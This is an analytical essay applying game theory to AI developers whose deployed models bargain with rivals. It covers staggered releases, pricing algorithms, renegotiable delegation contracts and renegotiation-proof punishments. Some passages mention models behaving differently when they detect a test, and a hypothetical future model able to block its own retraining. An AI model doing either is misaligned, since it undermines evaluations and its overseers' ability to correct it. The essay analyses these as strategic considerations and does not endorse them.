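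With simultaneous releases they can remain stuck on the worse procedure, because neither gains by switching alone. With staggered releases, one of them can switch, accept nothing for one period and wait for the other to follow. It is better off doing this if δ is above 0.4. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that sufficiently patient players always reach the best outcome in such games and stay there. Nobody can gain by threatening to leave it, since whoever carried out the threat would suffer as much as the other side. The result also holds when players can revise at random times, as long as no two can revise at once.

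This result stops holding once interests differ even a little. Lagunoff and Matsui cite a theorem by the economist Prajit Dutta, which implies that in most other games, very patient players who take turns can again end up with almost any division that gives each more than it could secure alone.

Rivals in a conflict are usually in that position, and staggered releases can make things worse for them. As an example, A and B play the game over ten units and release models in turn, with each model in use for two periods and δ at 0.99 per period. In one equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy, a developer that faces a tough model trains a yielding one only 43 per cent of the time. Otherwise it trains a tough one and hopes its rival's next model will yield. The two developers fight in about 40 per cent of periods and average about 3 units each, which either could have had by always yielding.

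If they released at the same time and chose afresh in every period, they would fight 16 per cent of the time and average 4.2 units. Staggered releases hurt them here because a developer that sees that its rival has a yielding model always responds with a tough one, so the two models never both yield. In other equilibria, one developer is always tough and the other always gives way.

Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues reach a more definite result for games in which players can revise their choices before a deadline. When two players prefer different equilibria, as in Chicken, the game almost always has a single outcome. Which player gets its preferred equilibrium depends on the payoffs and on how often each can revise relative to the other. A developer's lag may therefore matter mainly relative to its rival's.

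### Pricing algorithms

A seller's pricing algorithm is more like a trained disposition than a fixed price or capacity is, because it is a rule for responding to rivals. It runs automatically, and the seller can replace it only from time to time.

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, gives a two-day example. Two firms each earn 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the one with the lower price earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's algorithm charges the low price on the first day and copies firm 2's first-day price on the second. Firm 2 knows this and can choose its own algorithm on the first day. Firm 1 replaces its algorithm before the second day with probability μ.

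If firm 2 charges the low price on the first day, it earns at most 2 + 2μ over the two days. If it charges the high price first and the low price second, it earns at least 3 − 2μ. So when μ is below one quarter, firm 2 starts with the high price, but only because firm 1's rule of copying it will probably still be in place the next day.

In Salcedo's general model, customers and chances for firms to revise their algorithms arrive at random times, and each firm can see the other's current algorithm. If customers arrive often enough and revisions are rare enough, the firms' joint profits end up close to those of a monopoly in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

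*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) drops the requirement that revisions be rare. Its sellers use algorithms that respond almost instantly to each other's prices. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B loses nothing by copying A's price, because for now that also means charging the competitive price. When A next revises its algorithm, it sees that B will match a higher price, so it starts copying too and opens with the monopoly price. Permanent competition is therefore not a Markov perfect equilibrium. With two possible prices and standard kinds of demand, the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome.

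Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, work out how rare revisions must be for Salcedo's result to apply. They use an effective discount factor β = μ/(μ + *r*), where μ is now the average number of revisions per year and *r* is the interest rate. His result applies when β is close to zero. At 5 per cent interest, even a β of 0.5 means one revision every 20 years, and a β of 0.1 means one every 180 years. They consider five revisions a year more realistic, which gives a β of about 0.99.

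At such high values many outcomes are possible in subgame-perfect equilibrium, including permanent competition. Lamba and Zhuk still prefer the Markov result, because the other outcomes can require very odd behaviour. In one example with β at 0.85, the sellers use an irregular sequence of algorithms, starting with 13 competitive ones in a row, to discourage attempts to raise prices. Their preference rests on a judgement about what people would plausibly do, so it gives only moderate support to the claim that collusion is inevitable.

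If a developer's chances to revise come at random, the same β can replace δ^L in the lag calculation. The challenger then loses by challenging only if *h* is more than μ/*r* times *g*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in a year. At that rate and 5 per cent interest, the challenger would have to lose over 100 times as much per day from fighting as it stood to gain per day. If the dispute would end within a year on average anyway, the figure falls to just under five times.

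Sellers differ in how fast they can change prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers responded quickly to the slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30 per cent more.

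Brown and MacKay explain this without assuming collusion. A slow seller knows that a fast one will undercut any price it sets, so it has less reason to cut its price. In their simulation, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent compared with simultaneous price-setting. The faster seller earns more in this model, so having to keep a price fixed for longer is again a disadvantage.

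A rule is much more powerful when it both reacts quickly and stays in place. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm that has such an algorithm and a rival that cares only about profits in the current period. If the firm has commitment without speed, prices rise but the rival takes most of the benefit. If it has both, it can force the rival to charge more by threatening to undercut it before it can respond, and can then earn more than its share of what the two would have made by colluding. Commitment doesn't directly change the rival's incentives, but it stops the firm from abandoning its own plan for a quick profit.

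A deployed model has both features, since it answers within seconds and keeps its training until the developer changes it. Field evidence on pricing partly fits the idea. Lamba and Zhuk cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins in two-station markets only if both stations adopted them. That looks more like two rules responding to each other than one firm coercing another.

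### Whether a rival can read the disposition

In most of these models, the firm can't control how long a commitment lasts. Maskin and Tirole have in mind commitments that last because machinery has little scrap value, or because a price list takes time to print and send out. But a developer whose fight is going badly can end a commitment early, for instance by changing its AI's instructions overnight.

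A bigger difference is how easily the other side can learn the rule. *Pricing with algorithms* assumes that this is easy. There are 27 possible algorithms with three prices and 256 with four, but a seller can identify its rival's algorithm by trying each price once and watching the response. The responses come almost instantly, so the seller loses very little by doing this. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* questions how far Salcedo's result applies in practice, because the result depends on each algorithm being able to "decode" the others while they stay unchanged.

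The objection is much stronger for language models. A threat can come in many wordings and settings, so no short list of trials covers them all. A model may also give different answers to the same question, as in the tests by Jensen and colleagues, or behave differently if it detects signs of a test. A rival can be sure how the deployed agent responds to a serious threat only by making one, which may start the fight the rival was trying to avoid.

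A rival that cannot read a disposition may still learn to avoid provoking it. Brown and MacKay (2025) consider a firm that sees only its own prices and profits and gradually adjusts its price towards whatever earns more. The firm may not know that it has a competitor. A competitor that sets its prices by algorithm can still push the firm into charging more by quickly cutting its own price whenever the firm tries a lower one, so that the firm's price cuts never seem to bring in many customers.

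Something similar could work for a tough model in a procurement market, where rivals make thousands of small offers and can learn from the ones that go badly. In a single large dispute, a rival has no such record and must judge beforehand whether the model will fight. If it expects the model to concede in the first round, 69 rounds of certain retaliation will not deter it.

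## Renegotiation between a developer and its own agent

In the lag calculation, the developer changes its model unilaterally. Most economic theory about sending an agent to bargain assumes instead that the principal has signed a contract with the agent, such as a manager, a broker or a union, and needs the agent's agreement to change it. Economists have worked out in some detail when such a contract can still influence a rival who knows that the principal and agent might rewrite it.

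These contracts set payments that depend on what happens, so that the agent earns more by acting in ways the principal would not. They do not give the agent orders, and the agent has no other stake in the dispute.

### Contracts that a rival can and cannot see

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses a small bargaining game to show what a contract can do. A rival and a principal have 3 units to divide. The rival makes either a low offer, which leaves the principal 1 unit, or a high offer, which leaves her 2. If she refuses, both get nothing. She would accept either offer, since 1 unit is better than none, so in the only subgame-perfect outcome the rival makes the low offer and she accepts it.

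Suppose the principal hires an agent to answer for her, and his contract pays his usual fee only if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. If the rival can read this contract and nobody can change it, the rival makes the high offer. Polo and Tedeschi prove in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that when both sides use such contracts, any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure on its own can be an equilibrium.

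Most contracts are private, though. Katz's basic result in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) is that a contract cannot bind an agent towards rivals who cannot see it. A hidden contract has no influence on the rival, so the principal might as well choose one that makes the agent give the best response to whatever she expects the rival to do. The agent then plays as she would have, and the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with or without him.

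This answer holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that the principal adopts only to motivate the agent, or to share risk with him, may then act as commitments towards rivals as a side effect.

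Hidden contracts can also matter when the parties move in turn, because some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats. In one such equilibrium of the bargaining game, the rival makes the high offer because it expects the principal to refuse a low one. An agent with the right contract would refuse it, which makes the threat credible. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, add that the rival can often see that it faces an agent, even if it cannot see the agent's contract. In their version, the rival keeps $5 if the other side accepts its low offer and $1 if it makes the high one, so it makes the high offer only if it thinks the agent is at least 80 per cent likely to refuse the low one. They argue that the rival should think this, because nobody would pay for an agent who accepts whatever the principal would have accepted herself.

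A firm may use an AI negotiator because it is cheap or works at night, so a rival learns little about the model's disposition from the firm's decision to use one.

### Why renegotiation undoes the threat

The analysis so far assumes that the contract stays in force after the rival has moved. Suppose instead that the principal and the agent can rewrite it after the rival makes the low offer. If the agent refuses, as his contract encourages him to, he and the principal have nothing to share, but if he accepts, they have 1 unit. They can therefore change the contract so that he accepts, and divide the unit so that both are better off. The rival foresees this and makes the low offer.

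Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, give the general argument. A contract changes the outcome of a game only if it makes the agent act, in some situation, against the joint interest of the principal and agent. They cannot expect to reach that situation, because otherwise they would have written a contract that earned them more. It therefore arises only if the rival does something unexpected, such as defying their threat. Once it arises, the principal and agent have more to share if the agent acts in their joint interest, so they rewrite the contract.

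The rival therefore expects the agent to do whatever is best for the principal and agent together in every situation, which is what the principal would have done without an agent. Whether the contract is secret or public, the only outcomes that remain are the subgame-perfect outcomes of the game without it.

Renegotiation damages a commitment when it happens after the rival has moved. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that managers' contracts keep their strategic value when two competing firms can rewrite them only before competition starts and everyone can see the final versions.

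The argument also assumes that renegotiation takes no time, wastes no money and involves two parties who know the same things. If one of these assumptions fails, a contract can sometimes still bind.

### An agent who cannot prove what the rival did

Gerratana and Koçkesen suppose that the principal sees whether her agent accepted the rival's offer but never learns what the offer was. In the 2008 version of their bargaining game, the agent keeps whatever he gains from the bargaining but must pay the principal 2 if he accepts an offer and 0.5 if he refuses.

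| Rival's offer and agent's reply | Rival gets | Agent takes in | Agent pays principal | Agent is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, accepts | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Low, refuses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| High, accepts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High, refuses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent loses less by refusing a low offer than by accepting it, and does best by accepting a high one. A rival who expects this makes the high offer, so the principal gets 2.

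If the rival makes the low offer anyway, the agent asks the principal to let him pay her only 1 for accepting. She would agree if she knew the offer was low, because she would otherwise get 0.5. But an agent with a high offer would also like to pay only 1, and she would get 2 by refusing him. She believes the offer was high because she expected a high one, so she rejects any proposal that pays her less than 2. The agent cannot afford to pay 2 after a low offer, so the contract stays in force, he refuses the offer, and the threat is credible. Katz had already found this result for the ultimatum game.

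For the threat to work, the principal must be unable to check the rival's offer, even after the bargaining ends. If she could check it later, the agent could propose to pay 1 if the offer had been low and 2 if it had been high. She would have no reason to reject that proposal, so the threat would fail.

The same ignorance does not help in the battle of the sexes, a game that looks almost identical. A rival chooses one of two technical standards, and then the principal's side chooses. If both choose the rival's favourite, the rival gets 2 and the principal's side gets 1. If both choose the principal's favourite, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

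Without a contract, the principal would follow the rival's choice, so the rival picks the standard it prefers. The principal would like an agent who chooses her standard whatever the rival does. To get one, she needs a contract that makes him pay 2 for choosing her standard and at least 3 for choosing the rival's.

If the rival picks its own favourite standard anyway, the agent is about to choose the principal's standard, earn nothing and pay her 2. He offers instead to pay her 2.5 whichever standard he chooses. The principal does not know what the rival did, but 2.5 is better for her in every case, because under the old contract he would always choose her standard and she would get 2. She accepts, he switches to the rival's standard, and he loses 1.5 rather than 2. The rival can predict this, so the commitment fails.

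In the bargaining game, the principal has a reason not to renegotiate the contract because she doesn't know the rival's offer and the agent treats high and low offers differently. If she agrees to a change, she might give up the 2 units that a high offer would have brought her. If the agent instead does the same thing whatever the rival does, she always earns the same amount and can safely accept any proposal that pays her a little more.

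### Private costs

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies a firm that signs a labour contract meant to make it produce so much that a competitor would find entering its market unprofitable. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they agree to cut production as soon as a competitor enters, so the contract does not deter entry. If one side has private information, high production can survive, because no agreement to reduce it would give the informed side the right incentives.

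An entry game from Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* illustrates the mechanism. An entrant loses 1 if the incumbent fights and gains 2 if it gives way. The incumbent's costs are either low or high, and only the incumbent knows which. The incumbent always does better by giving way than by fighting. The remaining figures are invented: fighting instead of giving way lowers the payoff of a low-cost incumbent by 1 and that of a high-cost incumbent by 6, and 70 per cent of incumbents have low costs.

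Suppose the incumbent has agreed to pay a third party 5 units if it gives way. An incumbent with low costs will fight, since fighting costs it only 1 unit, while one with high costs will give way and pay the 5. The entrant's expected loss of 0.7 exceeds its expected gain of 0.6, so it stays out.

If a competitor enters anyway, an incumbent with low costs would like to buy its way out of the contract, but it will offer less than 1 because fighting costs it only 1. The third party cannot tell whether the offer comes from an incumbent with high costs, which would have to pay 5 if the third party refused. Refusing is therefore worth 30 per cent of 5, or 1.5 units, on average. This is more than the offer, so the third party refuses and the incumbent fights.

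Raising the payment from 5 to 7 makes the commitment worthless, although it seems to strengthen it. Every incumbent would now rather fight than pay, so the third party expects to receive nothing and will cancel the contract for a trivial sum. Gerratana and Koçkesen show more generally that a contract to fight regardless of one's costs does not survive renegotiation in this game.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, also rely on private information, but in their model both sides send agents, who act at the same time. Each principal publicly announces a contract and can then renegotiate it in secret. Whether the announcement has any effect depends partly on how each side's actions directly affect the opposing principal and on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each side wants to do more when the other does more.

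### Payments and delays

Renegotiation usually requires one party to compensate the other. In the bargaining game, the principal and agent together gain 1 unit by accepting a low offer, but both can benefit only if they can divide it suitably. *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints* (Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, 1993) considers pairs who cannot transfer payoffs in this way. Both can see what the rival has done and may then rewrite the contract. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, the contract still has a commitment effect in a certain class of games. The agent will not sign a change that would hurt it if nobody can make up the loss.

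Polo and Tedeschi find that every equilibrium possible without renegotiation survives even when the principal and agent can make side payments, provided that some money is wasted on each payment and the waste grows with the payment. This holds however small the waste. The original contract is written so that the agent's pay falls sharply if he departs from the plan. Suppose 1 per cent of any side payment is lost in fees, and departing from the plan would earn the pair 5 units. If the contract penalises the agent by 1,000 for departing, the principal has to pay him about 1,000 to do it. The fees come to about 10, more than the 5 units gained, so the change isn't worth making.

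This works only if the developer and its agent keep the original contract in force and add a payment. If they could cancel the contract, the size of the penalty would not matter.

Renegotiation can also take time. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who sends an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary can break off the talks to renegotiate his own contract. This delay preserves some of the commitment effect, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. The gain is smaller in markets where search is more efficient. Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, take the result to mean that delegation remains beneficial at any positive cost of renegotiation.

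In a much simpler case than Bester and Sákovics's, the seller's gain from using an agent is half the value that the delay from renegotiating would destroy. Suppose a sale is worth 100 units to the two sides together, and they would split it equally if they bargained face to face. The seller's agent holds out for more. If the buyer refuses, the seller calls the agent back and settles for an equal split, but the delay destroys 5 per cent of the value. The buyer can therefore get 47.5 by refusing, and will accept any deal that leaves it at least that much, so the agent can get the seller 52.5 rather than 50. If the delay destroyed only 0.1 per cent, the agent would gain the seller 0.05.

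Patience helps the commitment here, unlike in the lag calculation, because Bester and Sákovics consider a single sale and ask only whether the seller gains by sending an agent.

### Retraining needs no signature

A developer can retrain its model without the model's consent, so the frictionless argument applies even more directly to AI. When a rival calls the developer's bluff, the developer changes the model and keeps the whole gain. Several of the frictions that protect a contract from renegotiation also no longer work, because they depend on one party having a reason not to sign a new one.

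In this version of the bargaining game, a developer replaces the principal and its model replaces the agent. The developer can't see which offer the rival has made, but it can tell the model to accept anything. The model passes everything it wins to the developer. If the offer was high, the model would have accepted it anyway, so the developer still gets 2. If the offer was low, the developer gets 1 instead of nothing. The developer therefore has no reason to withhold this instruction, whatever it believes about the offer, so the rival can safely make the low one.

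The principal in Gerratana and Koçkesen's model knows just as little, but she has to worry that her agent is lying to keep more of the money. That worry makes the threat credible, and the worry disappears when the agent can't keep any money for itself.

Bensaid and Gary-Bobo's friction has no effect on the retraining of current models, because a developer doesn't need a model's consent to change it. If it did, current models would look like an extreme case of that friction, since a developer has no obvious way to compensate a model for a change and might never get its consent. The waste in Polo and Tedeschi's model is no substitute for the friction. Retraining costs money, but a developer cannot raise that cost by giving the model a harsher disposition, whereas a principal can raise the cost of a side payment by writing a harsher penalty.

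Delay is the exception, because time passes whether or not anyone has to agree. It again matters most when the deal has to be made soon, as in an auction that closes in an hour. Its effect also depends on what the model does during the delay. If the developer suspends the model, both sides lose only time, as when Bester and Sákovics's intermediary breaks off the talks. If the model stays in service, it keeps fighting, as in the lag calculation.

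### When the developer does not know which deals are stuck

A developer's ignorance can still protect a commitment if any change would affect many disputes at once. Suppose a model is negotiating many deals like the one in the bargaining game. Some are stuck because the rival has made a low offer that the model refuses. The developer knows roughly how many deals are stuck but not which ones.

The developer could retrain the model to be more accommodating and get 1 unit instead of nothing from each stuck deal. But suppose an accommodating model is also easier to talk down, so that it gets 1 unit instead of 2 in half of the other deals. If *s* is the share of deals that are stuck, the developer gains *s* and loses 0.5(1 − *s*) per deal on average, so retraining is worthwhile only if *s* is more than one third. A single rival that makes a low offer won't bring the share anywhere near one third,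 so the developer has no reason to retrain and that rival's deal stays stuck.

This protection can fail in two ways. If most rivals expect the developer to give in, they will make low offers, the share will pass one third, and the developer will give in. The developer may also be able to find the stuck deals by reading negotiation transcripts. It can then give new instructions for those deals alone and leave the model unchanged elsewhere. Gerratana and Koçkesen's result no longer holds, for a similar reason, if the principal can verify the rival's offer.

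Good record-keeping therefore weakens a developer's threats. But developers have strong reasons to know what their agents are doing, and few would give up that knowledge to strengthen their bargaining position.

Katz's point about side effects applies better here. A developer may have a rule that it adopted for reasons unrelated to any rival and would not want to drop during a dispute. Suppose a model refuses to hand over customers' records, whatever anyone threatens, because its developer worries about fraud. An extortionist who demands the records then faces a commitment, even though the developer did not design the rule as one. Retraining the model to comply might end this dispute, but it would expose every other customer to the same demand. The extortionist has to know about the rule and believe that the developer cares about fraud, which is easier to believe than that the developer enjoys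 fighting.

### Bringing consent back

Contract theory would apply more directly to a future model that had interests of its own and could block its retraining. But the model's power to refuse would not be enough to make the developer's commitment reliable. Agents in the frictionless case can refuse too, and the threat still fails because the principal can offer them enough that they agree. A developer might offer its model more computing time or a promise about its later treatment. The commitment would hold only if the developer had nothing the model wanted, or if the model did not trust the developer to deliver.

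A safer way to restore consent is to require it from an outsider. A developer could promise to pay an insurer a large sum if it replaced its tough model during a dispute. Because the insurer could release the developer from this promise, the insurer would be in the position of the third party in the entry game. If it does not know how much the fight is costing the developer, it may refuse a small settlement in the hope of receiving the full sum. As in that game, the sum has to be one the developer might actually pay. If the developer would keep fighting however much it lost rather than pay, the insurer has nothing to lose by releasing the developer for very little.

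Firms that rent a model from a developer are already in something like this position. They can usually change its instructions, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model or lift restrictions such as Anthropic's hard constraints. If a firm wanted the model to make a concession that the developer has ruled out, it would have to ask the developer to change the model. The developer may well refuse, because it has other customers and cannot easily check the firm's account of the dispute. Such a restriction may therefore bind the firm much more tightly than it binds the developer that wrote it.

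## Agreements between rivals to cancel a punishment

When two developers' tough models are fighting and the punishment hurts both sides, the developers can both gain by agreeing to back down together. They may therefore cancel the punishment even when neither would drop it alone.

### A fresh start after a breach

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this risk on its own, because a developer whose rival is defecting gains nothing by cooperating alone. Let one release be one period, and let each developer train each new model either to cooperate with its rival's model or to defect, which means taking advantage of it. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses these payoffs:

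| A's payoff, B's payoff | B's model cooperates | B's model defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's model cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A's model defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single release, each developer does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many releases, they can cooperate if each threatens to answer a breach by defecting forever. A developer that breaches gains 1 unit at once (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 unit in every later release (1 instead of 2). The discounted losses total δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters a breach if δ is at least 1/2. The threat is also subgame-perfect, since a developer that expects its rival to defect gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

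Suppose A breaches the agreement, then proposes that they cancel the punishment and both release cooperative models next time. B agrees, because it would get 2 per release instead of 1. But if A can count on this, it gets 3 once and 2 from every later release by breaching, which is more than it would get by keeping the agreement. The threat of punishment then deters neither developer.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, see an inconsistency in the threat to end cooperation after a breach. The threat works only if the players would carry it out, but players who believe they can cooperate have no reason to stop because one of them cheated once. Resuming cooperation would not be worth much either, since nothing would deter the next breach.

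The problem can arise in a rivalry that lasts only two releases. In another of Ray's examples, each side has three options. If both choose the first, they get 4 each, but either could get 5 by switching alone to the second. If both choose the second, they get 3 each, and if both choose the third, they get 1 each. Neither side can gain by switching alone from either of these last two outcomes. The two sides would like to agree on 4 each in the first release, followed by 3 each if both kept the agreement and 1 each if somebody broke it. But if they can talk again before the second release, they will not settle for 1 when they could have 3. The threat of getting 1 therefore deters neither side, and they get 3 each in both releases, one unit less in total than if they could not talk again.

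Retraining takes time, though, so a mutually harmful punishment has some deterrent effect even when everyone expects the developers to cancel it. For example, two models might meet daily and stop cooperating for good once the other side cheats, as Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing. The offender gains 1 unit on the day of the breach and loses 1 on every later day of mutual defection. If two such days pass before the developers have agreed on a fresh start and deployed it, the offender loses 1.97 units at a δ of 0.99 per day, which is more than it gained. If only one day passes, it loses 0.99, slightly less than it gained. When developers can quickly agree to change their models' instructions instead, the delay provides very little deterrence.

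### The weak and the strong test

Farrell and Maskin turned the argument into a test of equilibria. The test compares an equilibrium's continuations, meaning what its strategies prescribe from some point onwards, including points reached only after a breach. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. The idea is that the players already regard every continuation of their agreement as credible, so they can always switch to one they both prefer.

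We can compare continuations by converting each into an average payoff, the constant amount per release that would be worth the same. Permanent mutual defection averages 1 for each rival, and cooperation averages 2. An agreement that enforces cooperation by threatening permanent mutual defection fails the test, because both rivals would gain by cancelling the punishment and returning to cooperation.

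Two developers that always defect pass the weak test, because their equilibrium has only one continuation and so contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a strong test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent defection fails the strong test if a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives the developers 2 each.

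The economists Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed the weak test, which they called "internal consistency". According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray then used a different method to choose between rival agreements. In their theory, players can resist a tempting alternative if it is itself open to objection because some part of it is worse for both players than something in the original agreement. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with moderately patient players, Bernheim and Ray found cases in which only agreements that move through a repeating cycle survive.

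### A penalty paid to the other side

A punishment can pass both tests if the injured side wants it to go ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the offender can make amends by cooperating for one release while the other side defects, after which both return to cooperation. If the offender defects again instead, the punishment starts over at the next release.

Suppose A has cheated and its punishment is about to begin. A will get 0 in the coming release and 2 in each release after that, which averages (1 − δ) × 0 + δ × 2, or 2δ. B will get 3 and then 2, which averages 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ.

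| What happens next | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| A makes amends | 2δ | 3 − δ |
| B makes amends | 3 − δ | 2δ |

No row is worse for both developers than another. A would like to skip its punishment, but B would lose by agreeing, since 3 − δ is more than 2. The arrangement therefore passes the weak test. It also passes the strong test, because no mixture of the game's outcomes improves on any row for both developers.

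Each developer must also want to carry out its part. A developer that breaches while both are cooperating gains 1 unit now and loses 2 units in the next release, when it gets 0 instead of 2. This deters a breach if 2δ is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 1/2. An offender that refuses its punishment also gains 1 unit now, because it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It must then accept the punishment one release later and again lose 2 units, so the condition is the same. B prefers to punish A at any δ, because defecting earns it 3 and letting A off would earn it 2.

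The threshold of 1/2 is the same as under the threat of permanent defection, so in this game the prospect of renegotiation rules out a punishment without making cooperation any harder. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that Eric van Damme disproved a contrary claim in early notes by one of the theory's founders.

Impatience is unlikely to be the obstacle for AI developers. At 5 per cent interest and 69 days between releases, δ is about 0.99. It would fall below 1/2 only if the rivalry were more likely than not to end before the next release. Slow detection matters more. If B took three releases to notice that A's model was cheating, A would gain about 3 units, and amends would have to last two releases instead of one.

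The punishment would require both developers to release rather odd models. After its breach, A must release a model that keeps cooperating while B's model exploits it. Many cooperative models would not do this, because they retaliate when the other side cheats, and here retaliation would count as a refusal and restart the punishment. A's customers would bear the loss for a whole release, and some might leave. B must release a model that exploits a cooperative partner, then replace it with a cooperative one on time, or B becomes the offender.

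A and B could avoid the extra training by releasing models that keep a record of breaches and make amends themselves. A period would then be one encounter instead of one release, and an offender would make amends within hours or days.

### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin's main theorem says when an agreement can pass the weak test in any two-player game. Suppose the agreement gives A an average of *v*A and B an average of *v*B, and that each gets more than it could secure on its own. To punish A, the two sides need a pair of actions with two properties:

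- A's best reply to B's action gives A less than *v*A.
- B gets at least *v*B from the pair of actions.

Punishing B requires a similar pair with the roles reversed. If both pairs exist, sufficiently patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium with these payoffs. Without both pairs, no such equilibrium exists, except possibly when an offender's best reply gives it exactly what the agreement does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement gives each player 2, while an offender facing a defecting model can get at most 1 and the punisher gets 3.

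The proof contained an error that nobody corrected in print for thirty years. Some agreements give payoffs that no single pair of actions produces, so the players have to move between several pairs over time. At one step, Farrell and Maskin assume that two players can reach an intermediate payoff by each randomising separately. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, gives a game where each player has two actions and the payoff can only be reached if both act on the same coin toss. His draft repairs the proof under the original conditions. The published version, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, proves the result under slightly more demanding conditions. The error does not affect agreements to do the same thing in every release, such as mutual cooperation in the example above.

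How much weak renegotiation-proofness rules out depends on the game. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that, if the players are patient enough, almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium for which no feasible outcome is better for both players.

Farrell and Maskin give one of the rare exceptions, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 if they tie. If the players took turns winning, they would average 1/2 each. But whatever the punisher does, the offender has a reply that earns it at least as much as the punisher gets. So no punishment can favour one side over the other, and the players are left with the ordinary equilibrium, in which they choose at random and average 1/3 each. A slight change to the payoffs makes an efficient agreement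 possible again.

Unequal agreements are harder to protect from renegotiation. To punish the side with the small share, the other side must hold it below that share while still earning its own large one. Farrell and Maskin calculate the smallest shares that work for two firms dividing a monopoly profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each must get more than a ninth of the profit for the agreement to pass the weak test. If they compete on price, each must get nearly a third. If renegotiation were impossible, any positive share would be enough for patient firms. By analogy, a developer that holds out for almost everything may have no credible way to punish a rival for breaking the deal.

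Price competition is a difficult case because an offender can always slightly undercut the punisher and take its customers. Only randomly chosen prices solve this. Farrell and Maskin assume that each player can see the probabilities its rival used to choose its actions, but say that this assumption isn't strictly necessary. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, reply that there are counterexamples to that claim. A rival usually sees what a model did but not how likely the model was to do it, so results that depend on random punishments are a less reliable guide to AI.

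The result of the weak test can depend even on the units in which firms set prices. If firms don't randomise and can choose any price, however finely divided, the test eliminates everything except pricing at cost. Andersson and Wengström (2007) show in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* that when prices come in discrete steps, the test eliminates no relevant outcome.

### Fighting and conceding

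In the game over ten units, suppose A and B have agreed to release yielding models and get 5 each. A threat to answer a tough model with an endless fight fails the weak test, because both sides would rather return to 5 each than get nothing.

A threat to fight for just one release also fails, however good the terms that follow. Each side can always secure 3 units per release by yielding, so what follows the fight must be worth at least that much to each of them. Both would therefore gain by skipping the fight and going straight to the terms their agreement already sets for afterward. So no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium of this game calls for two models that are both certain to be tough.

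Concessions work better. After a breach, the offender can release yielding models for a time while its rival releases tough ones, which gives the offender 3 units and the rival 7. The offender gains 2 units from a breach and loses 2 in each release of concessions. One such release is not quite enough to deter a breach, because the loss comes later than the gain, but two are enough if δ is at least about 0.62. Neither side would want to abandon this punishment alone, since each side's model is the best reply to the other's. They also can't both gain by agreeing to cancel it, because they already share all 10 units.

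Once Bob has refused, Alice's advertising campaign from the opening example hurts them both, so both would gladly cancel it. A penalty that moved some of Bob's customers to Alice could survive, because she would gain from it.

However, B gains more while A is being punished than it does from cooperation, so B has a reason to accuse A of a breach that never happened. False accusations can't succeed in Farrell and Maskin's model, because each side sees everything the other has done. To rule them out, developers would need some way to check what a rival had deployed.

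A punishment that leaves the punisher no worse off can also pass the tests, which assume that rivals renegotiate only if both gain. In Ray's example, a lender punishes a default by insisting that the borrower invest in a less profitable project, which makes no difference to the lender. In practice, a small payment would probably persuade the lender to drop the punishment.

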